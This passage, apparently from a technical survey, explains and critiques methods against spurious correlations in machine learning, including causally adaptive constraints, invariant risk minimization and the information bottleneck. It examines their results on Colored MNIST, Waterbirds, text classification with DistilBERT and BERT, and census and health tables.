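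This is consistent with the other theorem because confounding generally breaks the second condition. In the earlier example, where a review was helpful if it gave details or was about a book, only the book reviews were positive, and half of the helpful positive reviews gave details. If half of the book reviews became negative and half of the other reviews became positive, that share would rise to two thirds. The content of helpful positive reviews would have changed, so the guarantee wouldn't apply. The two theorems concern different families of environments, and we need to know what produced the correlation to tell which family is relevant.

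Yi and colleagues also measure how much a classifier's loss varies with the attribute. For each label, they take the largest difference in average loss between two values of the attribute, then average these differences over the labels. Suppose a model's loss on waterbirds is 0.1 on water and 0.5 on land, and its loss on landbirds is 0.1 on land and 0.3 on water. If the two labels are equally common, the measure is (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3. Apart from sampling error, the loss in any environment of their family differs from the training loss by at most this measure.

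Conditional independence makes the measure zero, but the measure can also be zero without it, so the first step of Kaur and colleagues' argument has a gap. For example, a classifier for the coloured digits could give each label a probability of 50% when the digit is green, and give about 92% to the label that the shape indicates when the digit is red. Its average loss, measured as the number of bits needed to encode the correct label, would be about 1 bit for either colour and either label. The average loss therefore stays the same however colour and label are correlated, even though the predictions depend on colour within each label.

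The proof shows that the relation between the label and the predictions changes across environments, but its next step, that the average loss must therefore change too, doesn't follow. The gap does no practical harm in this example. The constraint rules out some classifiers that are risk-invariant by coincidence, but it keeps the best one, which always gives 75% probability to the label indicated by the shape and has a loss of only 0.81 bits.

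### Turning the graph into a penalty

Kaur and colleagues call their algorithm causally adaptive constraint minimization (CACM). The user supplies a record of each attribute in the training data, along with either a full causal graph or just which of the four relations each attribute has. The algorithm then runs in two phases.

- **Derive the constraints.** For each attribute, the algorithm checks whether every path between it and the real features is blocked. If so, the constraint is marginal independence. If not, the algorithm looks for a set of recorded variables, which may include the label, that blocks every path when we condition on it. It also conditions on the environment if the data record it.
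- **Penalize violations.** For each pair of values of the attribute, the algorithm measures the distance between the two distributions of the model's representation, using maximum mean discrepancy as Veitch and colleagues did. If the constraint is conditional, it does so separately within each label. It adds up the distances to get a penalty for that attribute.

Training adds these penalties to the ordinary loss, each with its own weight λ. For the digits that differ in both colour and angle, the colour penalty compares red and green digits with the same label and from the same environment. Each environment has only one angle, so the rotation penalty compares whole environments.

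The number of comparisons grows quickly. An attribute with five values has ten pairs, so with five labels and two environments the penalty is a sum of 100 distances. Some of these may be computed from very few images, as with the 5% of waterbirds that are on land. An early version of the paper describes this as the method's main limitation.

Satisfying the constraints also doesn't guarantee a good classifier. A model that gives the same answer for every image satisfies all of them, and only the ordinary loss steers training away from it. The method can't remove the influence of an unrecorded attribute either. Kaur and colleagues therefore describe the constraints as necessary but not sufficient.

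### Results on the digits

The digit experiments used a small network with two layers. These are some of the accuracies in the test environment:

| Training method | Colour | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| Marginal independence from the environment | 29.7% | 62.2% | 24.1% |
| Conditional independence from the environment | 29.4% | 62.3% | 32.2% |
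| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

On colour alone, CACM came within five points of the 75% ceiling. IRM scored at chance, and its score varied by only about 0.1 points between runs, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore the image. With both attributes, CACM was still far ahead of the other methods but not far above chance. The matching constraint made no real difference on rotation, where all the methods scored within about a point of one another.

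The colour comparison is uneven because only CACM received the colour of each training digit. The other methods received only the environment each digit came from, and colour predicts the label similarly well in both training environments. CACM's 40-point gain over ordinary training therefore comes from both the extra information and the right constraint, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

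### Results on the birds

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with ordinary training and 84.5% with the matched constraint. Here Kaur and colleagues used the background to define the environments, so the competing methods had the same information as CACM.

In the version with weather effects, ordinary training fell to 37.0%. Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group, reached 53.1%. The best of the 15 alternatives, which trains on blends of pairs of images, reached 64.7%, and CACM reached 70.5%. An appendix gives CACM's score here as 84.5% too, a figure probably copied from the simpler experiment. CACM had the advantage of being given the weather in each training picture. When Kaur and colleagues gave the other methods this information as well, by defining an environment for each combination of background and weather, the best of them scored only 57.7%.

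One of those alternatives makes it harder to say why CACM won. It penalizes differences between environments within each label. With environments defined by background, this is the same constraint that CACM derives for the background, but the method scored only 52.3%. Because both methods constrain the background in the same way, the 18-point difference must come from CACM's additional penalty for weather or from implementation details.

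### Right and wrong constraints on the toys

The small NORB experiments provide a cleaner test because Kaur and colleagues kept the method and the information the same and varied only the constraint on lighting. They used a larger network, already trained on ordinary photographs. Ordinary training reached 65.5% on this task.

| The model must be independent of lighting ... | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
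| over all the data | 72.7% |
| within each environment | 76.2% |
| within each label | 79.7% |
| within each label and environment | 85.4% |

The order matches the graph. The label causes the lighting, so conditioning on the label helps, and the environments contain different toys, so conditioning on the environment helps too. For the coloured digits, whose environments differ only in colour, also conditioning on the environment raised accuracy only from 69.7% to 70.4%.

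Even the worst constraint in the table did better than ordinary training, so a mismatched penalty isn't necessarily worse than none, but this depends on the penalty's strength, λ. As Kaur and colleagues increased λ, accuracy with a wrong constraint fell below 40%, while accuracy with the right one hardly changed. The wrong constraints score as well as they do in the table partly because λ was chosen to suit them.

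They also tested CACM with the wrong causal graph. With both lighting and azimuth varying, ordinary training scored 64.0% and CACM with the correct graph scored 69.6%. When they swapped the two attributes' roles, treating lighting as independent and azimuth as label-caused, CACM's score fell to 65.1%. That removes most of the benefit, but the size of the drop is uncertain because each CACM score has a standard error of 1.6 points.

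### Tuning without the test distribution

In all these experiments, Kaur and colleagues chose λ and the other settings using validation images with the same correlations as the test environment. For the digits and toys, they tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and trained every model for a fixed number of steps. For the birds, they also used the validation images to decide when to stop training. Using such images was common practice for these data sets and benefited all the methods, but anyone who deploys a classifier before the correlation changes doesn't have them. Their use may explain why ordinary training scored 30.9% on the coloured digits here, compared with 17.1% in the original experiment.

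If the validation images come from the training environments, a model that relies on colour will do better on them than one that relies on shape, so model selection will favour the wrong one. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) name this as a major reason why many published methods do poorly without access to the test distribution.

Their own method balances the data without test data, and nobody has to identify colour as the spurious feature or record it. Given a digit's label, only its colour helps predict which training environment it came from. They therefore train a network to summarise each image so that the summary and the label together predict the environment, which means the summary has to include the colour. They then pair each image with one from the same environment that has a similar summary but a different label, such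 as a red "high" digit with a red "low" one. Colour no longer predicts the label in the paired data, so a network trained on the pairs in the ordinary way has to use shape. They balance the validation images in the same way.

This reached 69.7% on Colored MNIST in the environment with the reversed correlation, and averaged 71.2% when each of the three environments served as the test in turn. CACM scored about the same, 70.4%, although it had access to the colours and to validation data resembling the test data. A high score on this data set is therefore weak evidence that modelling the causal graph in particular helps. The figures are from 2022, and both methods were tested on an artificial problem with one very simple shortcut.

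Li and colleagues don't distinguish between origins either. They concede that a cow does not produce the grass around it, but they treat every such correlation as an effect of the label because the model lacks the human knowledge needed to distinguish the cases. This is harmless for Colored MNIST, where the label does determine the colour. The method also needs training environments where the correlation differs in strength, since otherwise the colour would carry no information about the environment.

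### The evidence on confounding

The image experiments cover only independent and label-caused attributes. Conditional independence is valid for both, so a method that always imposed it on the recorded attributes would have used a correct constraint on all of these data sets. The experiments therefore show that marginal independence can be the wrong constraint, but not that conditional independence can be, and the theorem needs both claims.

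For that we need a confounded attribute, which Kaur and colleagues studied only in a small artificial data set with two numbers as input. One number is the real feature and has a complicated relation to the label. The other is the attribute, which is easier to use. In the label-caused version it equals the label in 90% of the examples from one training environment, in all the examples from the other and never in the test. In the confounded version, a hidden variable affects both the attribute and the label. A poster by Kaur and colleagues gives these accuracies, with every constraint applied within each environment:

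| Constraint | Label-caused attribute | Confounded attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal independence | 29.7% | 62.4% |
| Conditional independence | 94.1% | 56.0% |

The better constraint depends on the relation, as the theorem predicts. But its advantage is only about 6 points under confounding, compared with 64 when the label causes the attribute.

The confounded data also don't quite fit the theorem, which assumes that the relation between the real feature and the label stays fixed. As the paper describes the data, the hidden variable raises the label by 1 in 22.5% of the training examples but never in the test environment, so that relation changes too. Part of the 6-point difference could come from how this second change affects each penalty's results.

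The paper also describes a version with selection. In most of its training examples the attribute and the label add up to 4, and in the test environment the attribute always exceeds the label by 1. This version can't fill the gap, because conditional independence is also the right constraint for selected attributes. The helpfulness experiment on product reviews is still useful here because the marginal penalty gave the best accuracy on its worst test set, although the experiment only imitated confounding.

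## One training method tried on three origins of shortcut

Kaur and colleagues' constraints depend on how the shortcut arose and require the shortcut to be recorded for every training example. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs only training data divided into environments. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, report that IRM beat ordinary training on label-caused, confounded and selected shortcuts. They conclude that a shortcut's origin matters less than whether it is visibly unstable across the environments.

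### How invariant risk minimization works

IRM treats a model as two parts, a representation of the input and a classifier that turns the representation into a label. It looks for the pair with the smallest total loss over the training environments, such that no other classifier using the same representation does better in any single environment.

In the example of cows and camels, the ground might indicate the right animal in 80% of photographs from one country and 90% from another. The best classifier based on the ground would then be 80% confident in the first country and 90% in the second, so no single one is best in both. The shape indicates the right animal 75% of the time in both countries, so a representation of the shape alone meets the condition.

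This is a two-level problem, because checking the condition means solving a separate training problem for each environment inside the main one. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version with a penalty:

total over environments of [ loss + λ × (slope)² ]

The slope measures how the loss in an environment would change if we multiplied all the model's scores by a number slightly above 1. If the slope is zero, making the model more or less confident on every input would not lower the loss in that environment.

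In the coloured-digit example, colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so a model that uses only colour learns to be 85% confident. This is too confident for the first environment and not confident enough for the second, which gives slopes of 0.087 and −0.087. The penalty is λ times the sum of their squares, 0.015. A model that uses only shape can be 75% confident in both environments, with slopes of zero and therefore no penalty. Its ordinary loss, summed over both environments, is 0.28 higher, so its total loss is lower than the colour model's once λ exceeds about 19.

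The penalty requires less than the original condition. A model that is overconfident about some images and underconfident about others can have a slope of zero in every environment and still rely on colour. Kamath and colleagues showed that, because of this gap, the practical version can generalize worse than ordinary training even on very simple problems. As with the independence penalties, only the ordinary loss rules out a model that gives every image a score of zero.

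IRM also depends on differences between the environments. If we split a data set in half at random, the best classifier for any representation is the same in both halves, so the condition rules nothing out. Splitting by an arbitrary variable can create differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation. Their guarantee for linear models requires the number of environments to grow with the number of inputs. In practice, two were enough for the coloured digits, where IRM reached 66.9% accuracy with the correlation reversed, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training and 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. But IRM did no better than chance in Kaur and colleagues' experiments on the same problem, so the result may depend heavily on the training setup.

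### When the real features already determine the label

Unusually, the colour of the coloured digits contains information about the label that their shape lacks, because the colour follows the label after the random flips. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the real features partially informative in such cases. Real features are fully informative if, once we know them, the rest of the input adds no information about the label.

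They expect most data labelled by people to be of the second kind, because someone can label a clear photograph of a cow without looking at the grass. If the photograph is blurred, the labeller may use the background, and the real features are then only partially informative.

The distinction affects whether IRM helps. These are accuracies on two versions of Colored MNIST, one with label noise and one without. The bottleneck is an extra penalty, explained below.

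| Training method | With label noise | Without label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 60.3% |
| IRM | 67.0% | 61.5% |
| Ordinary training with bottleneck | 50.2% | 71.8% |
| IRM with bottleneck | 67.7% | 71.8% |

IRM gained 50 points with label noise and about one without it. In an earlier comparison, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* found IRM far ahead of ordinary training when colour was confounded or label-caused, but level with it when selection produced the correlation. The selected version was also the only one without label noise, so the comparison can't show whether the noise or the correlation's origin explains the difference.

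### A classifier with no training errors

Ahuja and colleagues explain the failure with an example that has two features, each either 0 or 1 in training. The real feature always equals the label. The spurious feature usually equals the label too, more often in some environments than in others. A classifier computes a score by multiplying each feature by a weight, adding the products and subtracting half the sum of the weights. It predicts label 1 if the score is at least zero.

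With a weight of 1 on the real feature and 0.5 on the spurious one, the results are:

| Real feature | Spurious feature | True label | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | −3 | 1 | −1.25 | 0 |

The first four rows cover everything that can occur in training, and the classifier gets them all right. Its error is therefore as low as possible in every environment, which satisfies IRM's condition and also minimizes the average error. But if the spurious feature is −3 in new data, the score drops to −1.25 and the prediction is wrong. Adding more training environments doesn't prevent this error.

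Reversing the correlation would do no harm here, because the classifier is right about all four combinations of 0 and 1. The error comes from a value outside the training range. Ahuja and colleagues call the relevant condition support overlap, which means that every value that can occur in new data also occurs in some training environment. For linear classification with fully informative real features that separate the labels cleanly, they prove three results:

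- If the real features can take new values, no method can guarantee good performance, because different boundaries between the labels fit the training data equally well.
- If every combination of real and spurious features in new data also occurs in training, both ordinary training and IRM succeed, even if they use the spurious feature.
- If only the spurious features can take new values, both methods fail.

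Linear regression doesn't need support overlap. Its predictions must match the label's numerical value, which determines the weights, while a classifier's output only needs the correct sign.

### What the information bottleneck adds

The information bottleneck handles the case where only the spurious features take new values. Among models that predict well, it selects the one with the least information in its representation. If the two features in the example agree 90% of the time, keeping both takes about 1.47 bits and keeping one takes 1 bit. Only the real feature gives perfect predictions by itself, so the bottleneck keeps that one. In practice, Ahuja and colleagues penalize the variance of the model's output, which is easier to calculate.

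Compression alone can favour the wrong feature. For example, a label might depend, with some noise, on whether two real features differ, while a single spurious feature predicts the label more accurately. The real features take two bits and the spurious one takes one, so the bottleneck penalty would favour the spurious feature. IRM's condition excludes the spurious feature if its accuracy varies between environments. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the two penalties, which worked well on both versions of Colored MNIST.

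The bottleneck also speeds up training. In the two-feature example, training without the bottleneck eventually shifts all the weight to the real feature, but very slowly. When training with the bottleneck has brought the spurious weight below a thousandth of the real one, training without it would still leave the spurious weight at 9% or more. This slowness may partly explain why ordinary training does badly even when new data contain no new values.

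The combination is less convincing on photographs. On a version of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, it scored 25.1%, compared with 31.7% for the bottleneck alone, 22.7% for ordinary training and 18.5% for IRM alone. Yoshida and Naganuma (2024) say in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* that no practical version of IRM generally beats well-tuned ordinary training. On Colored MNIST, they found that versions with higher out-of-distribution accuracy had lower in-distribution accuracy, and took this as a sign that the methods had missed the invariant features. But some loss of in-distribution accuracy is unavoidable on that data set, because colour is the better predictor in training.

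### Three origins in three sets of texts

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on shortcuts of each origin in three data sets. The tasks were to predict from the text of a book review whether readers found it helpful, to sort news articles into four topics, and to decide whether a plot description belongs to a thriller or a romance. They treat the first two tasks as causal-direction and the third as anti-causal.

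Each experiment had two training environments where the shortcut was useful to different degrees, and a test set where it was misleading.

- **Label-caused.** They inserted a word chosen according to the label, such as "moon" or "sun" in book reviews, before every common function word. It matched the label 70% of the time in one environment, 90% in the other and never in the test set. They also gave 20% of the training examples wrong labels so that the real signal would not dominate.
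- **Confounded.** A hidden variable changed some of the labels and also determined the inserted word. The word followed the hidden variable 99% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, and always contradicted it in the test set.
- **Selected.** They inserted nothing and instead chose examples by a feature the texts already had. This was the star rating for book reviews and the length for the other two data sets. Typical combinations, such as a long description of a romance, made up 70% of one environment, 90% of the other and none of the test set.

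The model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Its representation stayed fixed, and both methods trained only a linear classifier on top. The results are averages over three runs:

| Origin | Data set | Ordinary training, out-of-distribution | IRM, out-of-distribution | IRM's gain out-of-distribution | IRM's loss in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-caused | Book reviews | 11.7% | 67.2% | 55.5 | 5.6 |
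| Label-caused | News | 41.7% | 79.8% | 38.1 | 4.1 |
| Label-caused | Plots | 14.7% | 72.8% | 58.1 | 2.2 |
| Confounded | Book reviews | 50.1% | 63.8% | 13.7 | 3.6 |
| Confounded | News | 24.4% | 69.9% | 45.5 | 11.7 |
| Confounded | Plots | 62.2% | 69.1% | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Selected | Book reviews | 54.4% | 72.1% | 17.7 | 5.5 |
| Selected | News | 75.6% | 83.6% | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Selected | Plots | 20.9% | 70.1% | 49.2 | 7.8 |

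IRM was more accurate than ordinary training out of distribution in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate in distribution. Its average out-of-distribution accuracy was 73% for label-caused shortcuts, 68% for confounded ones and 75% for selected ones. Because these averages are similar, most of the variation in IRM's gains comes from how badly ordinary training failed.

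Two further experiments varied the difference between the environments and the amount of label noise. IRM did not help when the two environments were identical, but even a small difference in the shortcut's strength made it useful, and larger differences tended to help more. When Grunenwald and colleagues added label noise, ordinary training relied more on the shortcut, while IRM changed much less. On the news articles with the label-caused shortcut, ordinary training scored 80.7% without noise and IRM scored 73.3%. With 20% noise, ordinary training fell to 41.0%, while IRM reached 80.2%. This fits Ahuja and colleagues' distinction, because the text of a news article nearly determines its topic unless the labels are noisy.

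Results in the appendix conflict with the main table. In the search for λ, ordinary training beat IRM on the confounded shortcut in all three data sets, at all four noise levels and for every λ tried. On book reviews with 20% noise, for example, ordinary training scored 75.2% and IRM at most 72.3%. The paper nevertheless reports that IRM won consistently in this search. In the main table, ordinary training scored only 50.1% on the confounded book reviews, so the shortcut was probably less misleading in the search. IRM's advantage under confounding seems to depend on the details of the set-up. As in Kaur and colleagues' work, λ was chosen using data in which the correlation had already changed.

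### Gender in biographies and actors in film reviews

Grunenwald and colleagues then tried shortcuts closer to those in real data. They used Bias in Bios, a set of about 400,000 short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one, such as physician and nurse, and trained a model to tell them apart. People were of the usual gender for their profession in 99% of the biographies in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the test set, everyone was of the minority gender for their profession.

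Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.35% with ordinary training to 78.78% with IRM, and it rose for every pair. The gain was larger for the five pairs with the most similar biographies (28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five least similar (58.4% to 85.3%), presumably because the model relies more on gender when the professions are hard to tell apart. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM reached 47.1%, which is still below chance.

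The link between gender and profession exists in the world, but Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the biographies to set its strength in each environment, so the differences between environments came from selection. They also flipped 25% of the training labels because the professional vocabulary was otherwise too informative. In an additional test with six professions, run once, a model trained the ordinary way scored 70.6% when the gender link was reversed, so the shortcut mattered much less when the professions differed more.

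The other data set, ActorCorr, consists of film reviews with some actors' names replaced. The name Morgan Freeman went with positive reviews and Adam Sandler with negative ones, always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. Only 5% of the reviews contained the cue. Each test review appeared three times, once in its original form, once with the matching name and once with the misleading name.

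| Test reviews | Ordinary training | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| With the matching name | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| With the misleading name | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| Pooled out-of-distribution accuracy | 73.9% | 70.4% |

The strong penalty greatly reduced the effect of the names but also lowered overall accuracy from 0.739 to 0.704. A weaker penalty (λ = 10) raised accuracy slightly, to 0.745, but left most of the reliance on names in place. On average, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points with ordinary training, 14.6 with the weak penalty and 4.9 with the strong penalty.

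The last figure overstates the method's success because it averages two effects that partly cancel. With the strong penalty, the misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points and raised it on positive reviews by 5.1. The model still used the names, and Adam Sandler's name now made it more likely to recognise a positive review. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the fixed representation already associates the two actors with different sentiments, so one penalty can't remove both effects at the same rate.

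### How far the experiments isolate origin

These experiments don't show that origin matters little, because they changed other things along with the origin. The label-caused and confounded shortcuts were inserted words, while the selected ones were star ratings and text lengths, which may be harder to read from the representation.

The shortcuts also differed in strength. According to the appendix, the hidden variable equalled the original label in half of the examples and was random in the rest. When it differed from a book review's original label, it replaced that label 80% of the time. This means the inserted word should match the training label in about 94% of the reviews in one environment and 86% in the other, compared with 70% and 90% for the label-caused word. The confounded shortcut was therefore stronger on average but varied less between environments.

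None of these shortcuts was a necessary feature like "not". Replacing "moon" with "sun", or one actor's name with another's, doesn't change the correct label. The star rating is the least clear case, because a reviewer's satisfaction might affect how useful the review is. In principle, IRM could handle necessary features well. In the restaurant grammar, for example, a representation that combines the copula and the adjective meets IRM's condition no matter how often reviewers negate, so the model doesn't have to discard either word. The experiments don't test whether IRM finds such combinations.

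The fixed representation also limits the results. A large network can memorise tens of thousands of noisy examples, which a linear classifier with a few hundred weights can't do. Once the network's training loss is close to zero in every environment, the slopes are too, and the penalty has almost no effect. Grunenwald and colleagues fixed the representation to make the comparison cleaner, and they acknowledge that IRM may behave differently when the whole model is trained.

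The experiments also compared IRM only with ordinary training. They included neither a marginal nor a conditional independence penalty, so they can't show whether choosing the wrong penalty for a given origin would have done harm.

### Whether the result contradicts the theorem

Kaur and colleagues proved that no single independence constraint suits every relation between an attribute and the label. They count IRM among the methods with a fixed constraint, since IRM requires the label to be independent of the environment given the representation. IRM's nine successes might therefore look like a counterexample to this result.

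These results don't contradict the theorem, which implies that a fixed constraint will fail on some data set, but not necessarily for every origin. Whether IRM's constraint is correct depends on what changes between environments, and Grunenwald and colleagues deliberately chose changes that keep it correct. In the confounded experiments, they changed only the link between the hidden variable and the inserted word. According to their appendix, IRM fails systematically if the hidden variable's effect on the label changes instead, and it may fail if the hidden variable becomes more or less common. In the plot descriptions, they kept the two genres equally common because a change in label frequencies can also violate the constraint in an anti-causal task.

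The earlier example, where a review is helpful if it gives details or is about a book and only book reviews are positive, shows how confounding can mislead IRM. Suppose that half of the reviews in one environment are about books, and 80% in another. These are the shares of helpful reviews:

| What the model knows about the review | 50% books | 80% books |
|---|---|---|
| Gives details | 100% | 100% |
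| Gives no details | 50% | 80% |
| Gives no details, positive | 100% | 100% |
| Gives no details, negative | 0% | 0% |

If the model uses only the details, the best prediction for a review without them differs between the environments, so this representation violates IRM's condition. Adding sentiment makes the predictions stable and perfect. IRM would therefore keep sentiment, which is the shortcut, because it reveals whether the review is about a book. The model would then fail if people started writing negative reviews of books. A marginal independence penalty, which is the right penalty for this graph, would instead make the model's predictions independent of sentiment.

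The confounded experiments also depart from the theorem's graph, in which the real features are independent of the attribute overall. In the experiments, the hidden variable often equalled the original label, so the inserted word was correlated with the content of the text. Marginal independence would have been the wrong constraint, so the experiments don't test the case where the theorem requires marginal independence.

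### Shortcuts that occur naturally in language inference

In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) trained all of BERT instead of keeping its representation fixed. They moved in steps from artificial data to naturally occurring shortcuts in inference data. Their environments differed in the strength of a known shortcut, much like those Grunenwald and colleagues used. Grunenwald and colleagues, however, describe the study as treating MNLI's genres as environments.

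In a toy version of the task, with sentences of one or two letters, reversing the shortcut left IRM with every answer right and ordinary training with every answer wrong. Dranker and colleagues then added a marker to real sentence pairs from SNLI. The marker matched the label in 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other, the same rates as in the later experiments with words caused by the label.

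| Marker matches the label in ... | Ordinary training | IRM | Trained without markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of test pairs | 93.5% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| 33% of test pairs | 85.2% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| no test pairs | 79.2% | 83.5% | 88.9% |

When the marker was always wrong, IRM gained only 4.3 points over ordinary training, compared with at least 38 for the label-caused words in the later experiments. BERT was about 90% accurate without the marker, while the marker alone would give 80%, so relying on the marker would have helped less in ordinary training. The labels also had no added noise. This suggests that the strength of the real signal affects IRM's advantage at least as much as the shortcut's origin does, though the models and tasks also differ.

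The natural shortcuts were word overlap and cues in the hypothesis, such as negation, so this study did include necessary features. To build environments, Dranker and colleagues trained a weak model whose only input was the shortcut. They then mixed the pairs it classified correctly with those it misclassified, in ratios of 70 to 30 and 90 to 10, and added pairs without a clear cue.

On pairs with misleading hypothesis cues, accuracy rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 65.1% with IRM. On pairs with misleading overlap, the F1 score, which here weights both labels equally, rose from 62.7% to 64.1%, a gain well within the variation between runs. IRM did better than ordinary training on entailments with little overlap, but slightly worse on non-entailments with high overlap and worse on HANS. Part of the difficulty is that the people who labelled the pairs disagreed more often about the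 misleading ones.

IRM did best when the shortcut was strong and affected many of the examples, and the training set was large. It lost its advantage when Dranker and colleagues reduced any of these. In some runs, performance also fell to near chance even on the training data, which the ordinary loss should have prevented.

The evidence for IRM is weaker still when nobody designs the environments around a shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues cite WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring changes such as new sources of data, where IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training. Designing the environments also removes much of the reason to use IRM, because the experimenters could use the same information to balance the data directly. They needed to know each person's gender to set the strength of the gender link in the biographies, and they needed a model of the shortcut to set its strength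 in the inference data. Neither study compares IRM with balancing the data.

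## Census and health records, where non-causal features help

Balancing, erasure, independence penalties and IRM all aim to stop a model from relying on a spurious feature, but in census and health records, models that keep features with no causal effect on the label often predict better, even for groups of people missing from the training data. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared models that used only causes of the label with models that used every feature. On all 16 tasks, the models with every feature were at least as accurate, within the margin of error, both in and out of distribution.

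### Sorting features by their causal role

The data are tables in which each row usually describes a person and each column a feature. In one task, the model predicts whether an employed adult earns at least $56,000 a year. It trains on people from all of the United States except New England and is tested on people from New England.

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and a doctor's advice:

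- **Causal** features almost certainly affect the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- **Arguably causal** features include all of these, plus any others that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may also affect them.
- **Anti-causal** features are almost certainly effects of the label.
- **Other** features have no clear causal link to the label.

In the diabetes task, the causal features are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Body mass index is only arguably causal, because obesity raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure and past strokes are anti-causal, and the state where someone lives is in the last group.

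| Task | Test environment | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | no high-school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | the South | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Hypertension | overweight or obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Death in hospital | patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

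### Accuracy in new environments

The advantage of using every feature varied a lot between tasks. Out-of-distribution accuracies ranged from roughly 60% to 80% on the income task. On the diabetes task, they were all within about one percentage point of each other, including the accuracy of always predicting the more common label.

The causal features often carried little information. In seven tasks, models that used only these features mostly predicted the more common label. In new environments, their accuracy fell significantly more in seven tasks than that of models with every feature. It fell less in only one task, predicting death in hospital, where the model again just predicted the more common outcome.

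Anti-causal features used alone were no better than a constant prediction, and they did extremely badly out of distribution in two of the five tasks that had them. Adding them to the causal features still improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks.

Nastl and Hardt also tried IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks that had enough training environments. None beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that try to discover causes from the data rarely found any. One classified weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly an effect.

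The sorting may contain mistakes, so they repeated the comparison after removing each causal feature in turn, and after adding single features to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, which was to predict whether students answer questions correctly in an online learning tool. All of these subsets left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill almost certainly affects whether a student answers correctly, so the exception doesn't favour causal features.

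These checks cover single mistakes well but combinations of mistakes less well. The 23 features in the income task have about 8 million subsets, so 500 random ones are unlikely to include the true set of causes.

### How much the non-causal features contribute

Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight of the benchmark's data sets, and their averages show which features account for the gain. The first row below is XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. VREx is a method meant to equalize the loss across environments.

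| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

These are out-of-distribution accuracies. With XGBoost, adding the arguably causal features raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and adding the rest raised it by another 0.3. For three of the five methods, adding the rest lowered accuracy. Most of the gain therefore comes from features that may well be causes, such as occupation and education in the income task. The comparison is stronger evidence against choosing causes very cautiously than against using only causes. It is also a poor guide to which methods are better, because the accuracies are averaged over five random settings of each method rather than taken from its best setting.

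Another of Nastl and Hardt's experiments gives better evidence that non-causal features help. They removed such features one at a time, and in six tasks, removing certain features with no clear causal link to the label significantly lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. For example, marital status helped to predict income, and opinions on abortion or gun control helped to predict whether someone voted. Nastl and Hardt suggest that these features carry information about a person's social and economic circumstances that is missing from the rest of the record.

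### A hidden cause that shifts

Reddy and colleagues use this idea to explain the whole result. The usual argument for causal features, that the label depends on its causes in the same way everywhere, assumes that the record includes all the relevant causes. If a hidden variable affects both a recorded cause and the label, and its distribution differs between environments, the relation between the recorded cause and the label can change.

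Their main illustration is a regression in which the outcome rises with the input in every environment, but the line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Some invented numbers show how it happens. Suppose that sicker patients get higher doses of a drug, the drug helps, and the hospitals don't record how sick the patients are. Each extra unit of dose adds 1 to a patient's recovery score, and each unit of severity subtracts 2:

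recovery = 10 + dose − 2 × severity

| Hospital | Severity (not recorded) | Doses | Recovery scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 11, 12, 13 |
| B | 4 | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 8, 9 |
| C | 8 | 9, 10, 11 | 3, 4, 5 |

The slope is 1 within each hospital but −0.88 for the pooled line, so the drug appears harmful. In Reddy and colleagues' version, IRM, VREx and group DRO also got the direction wrong.

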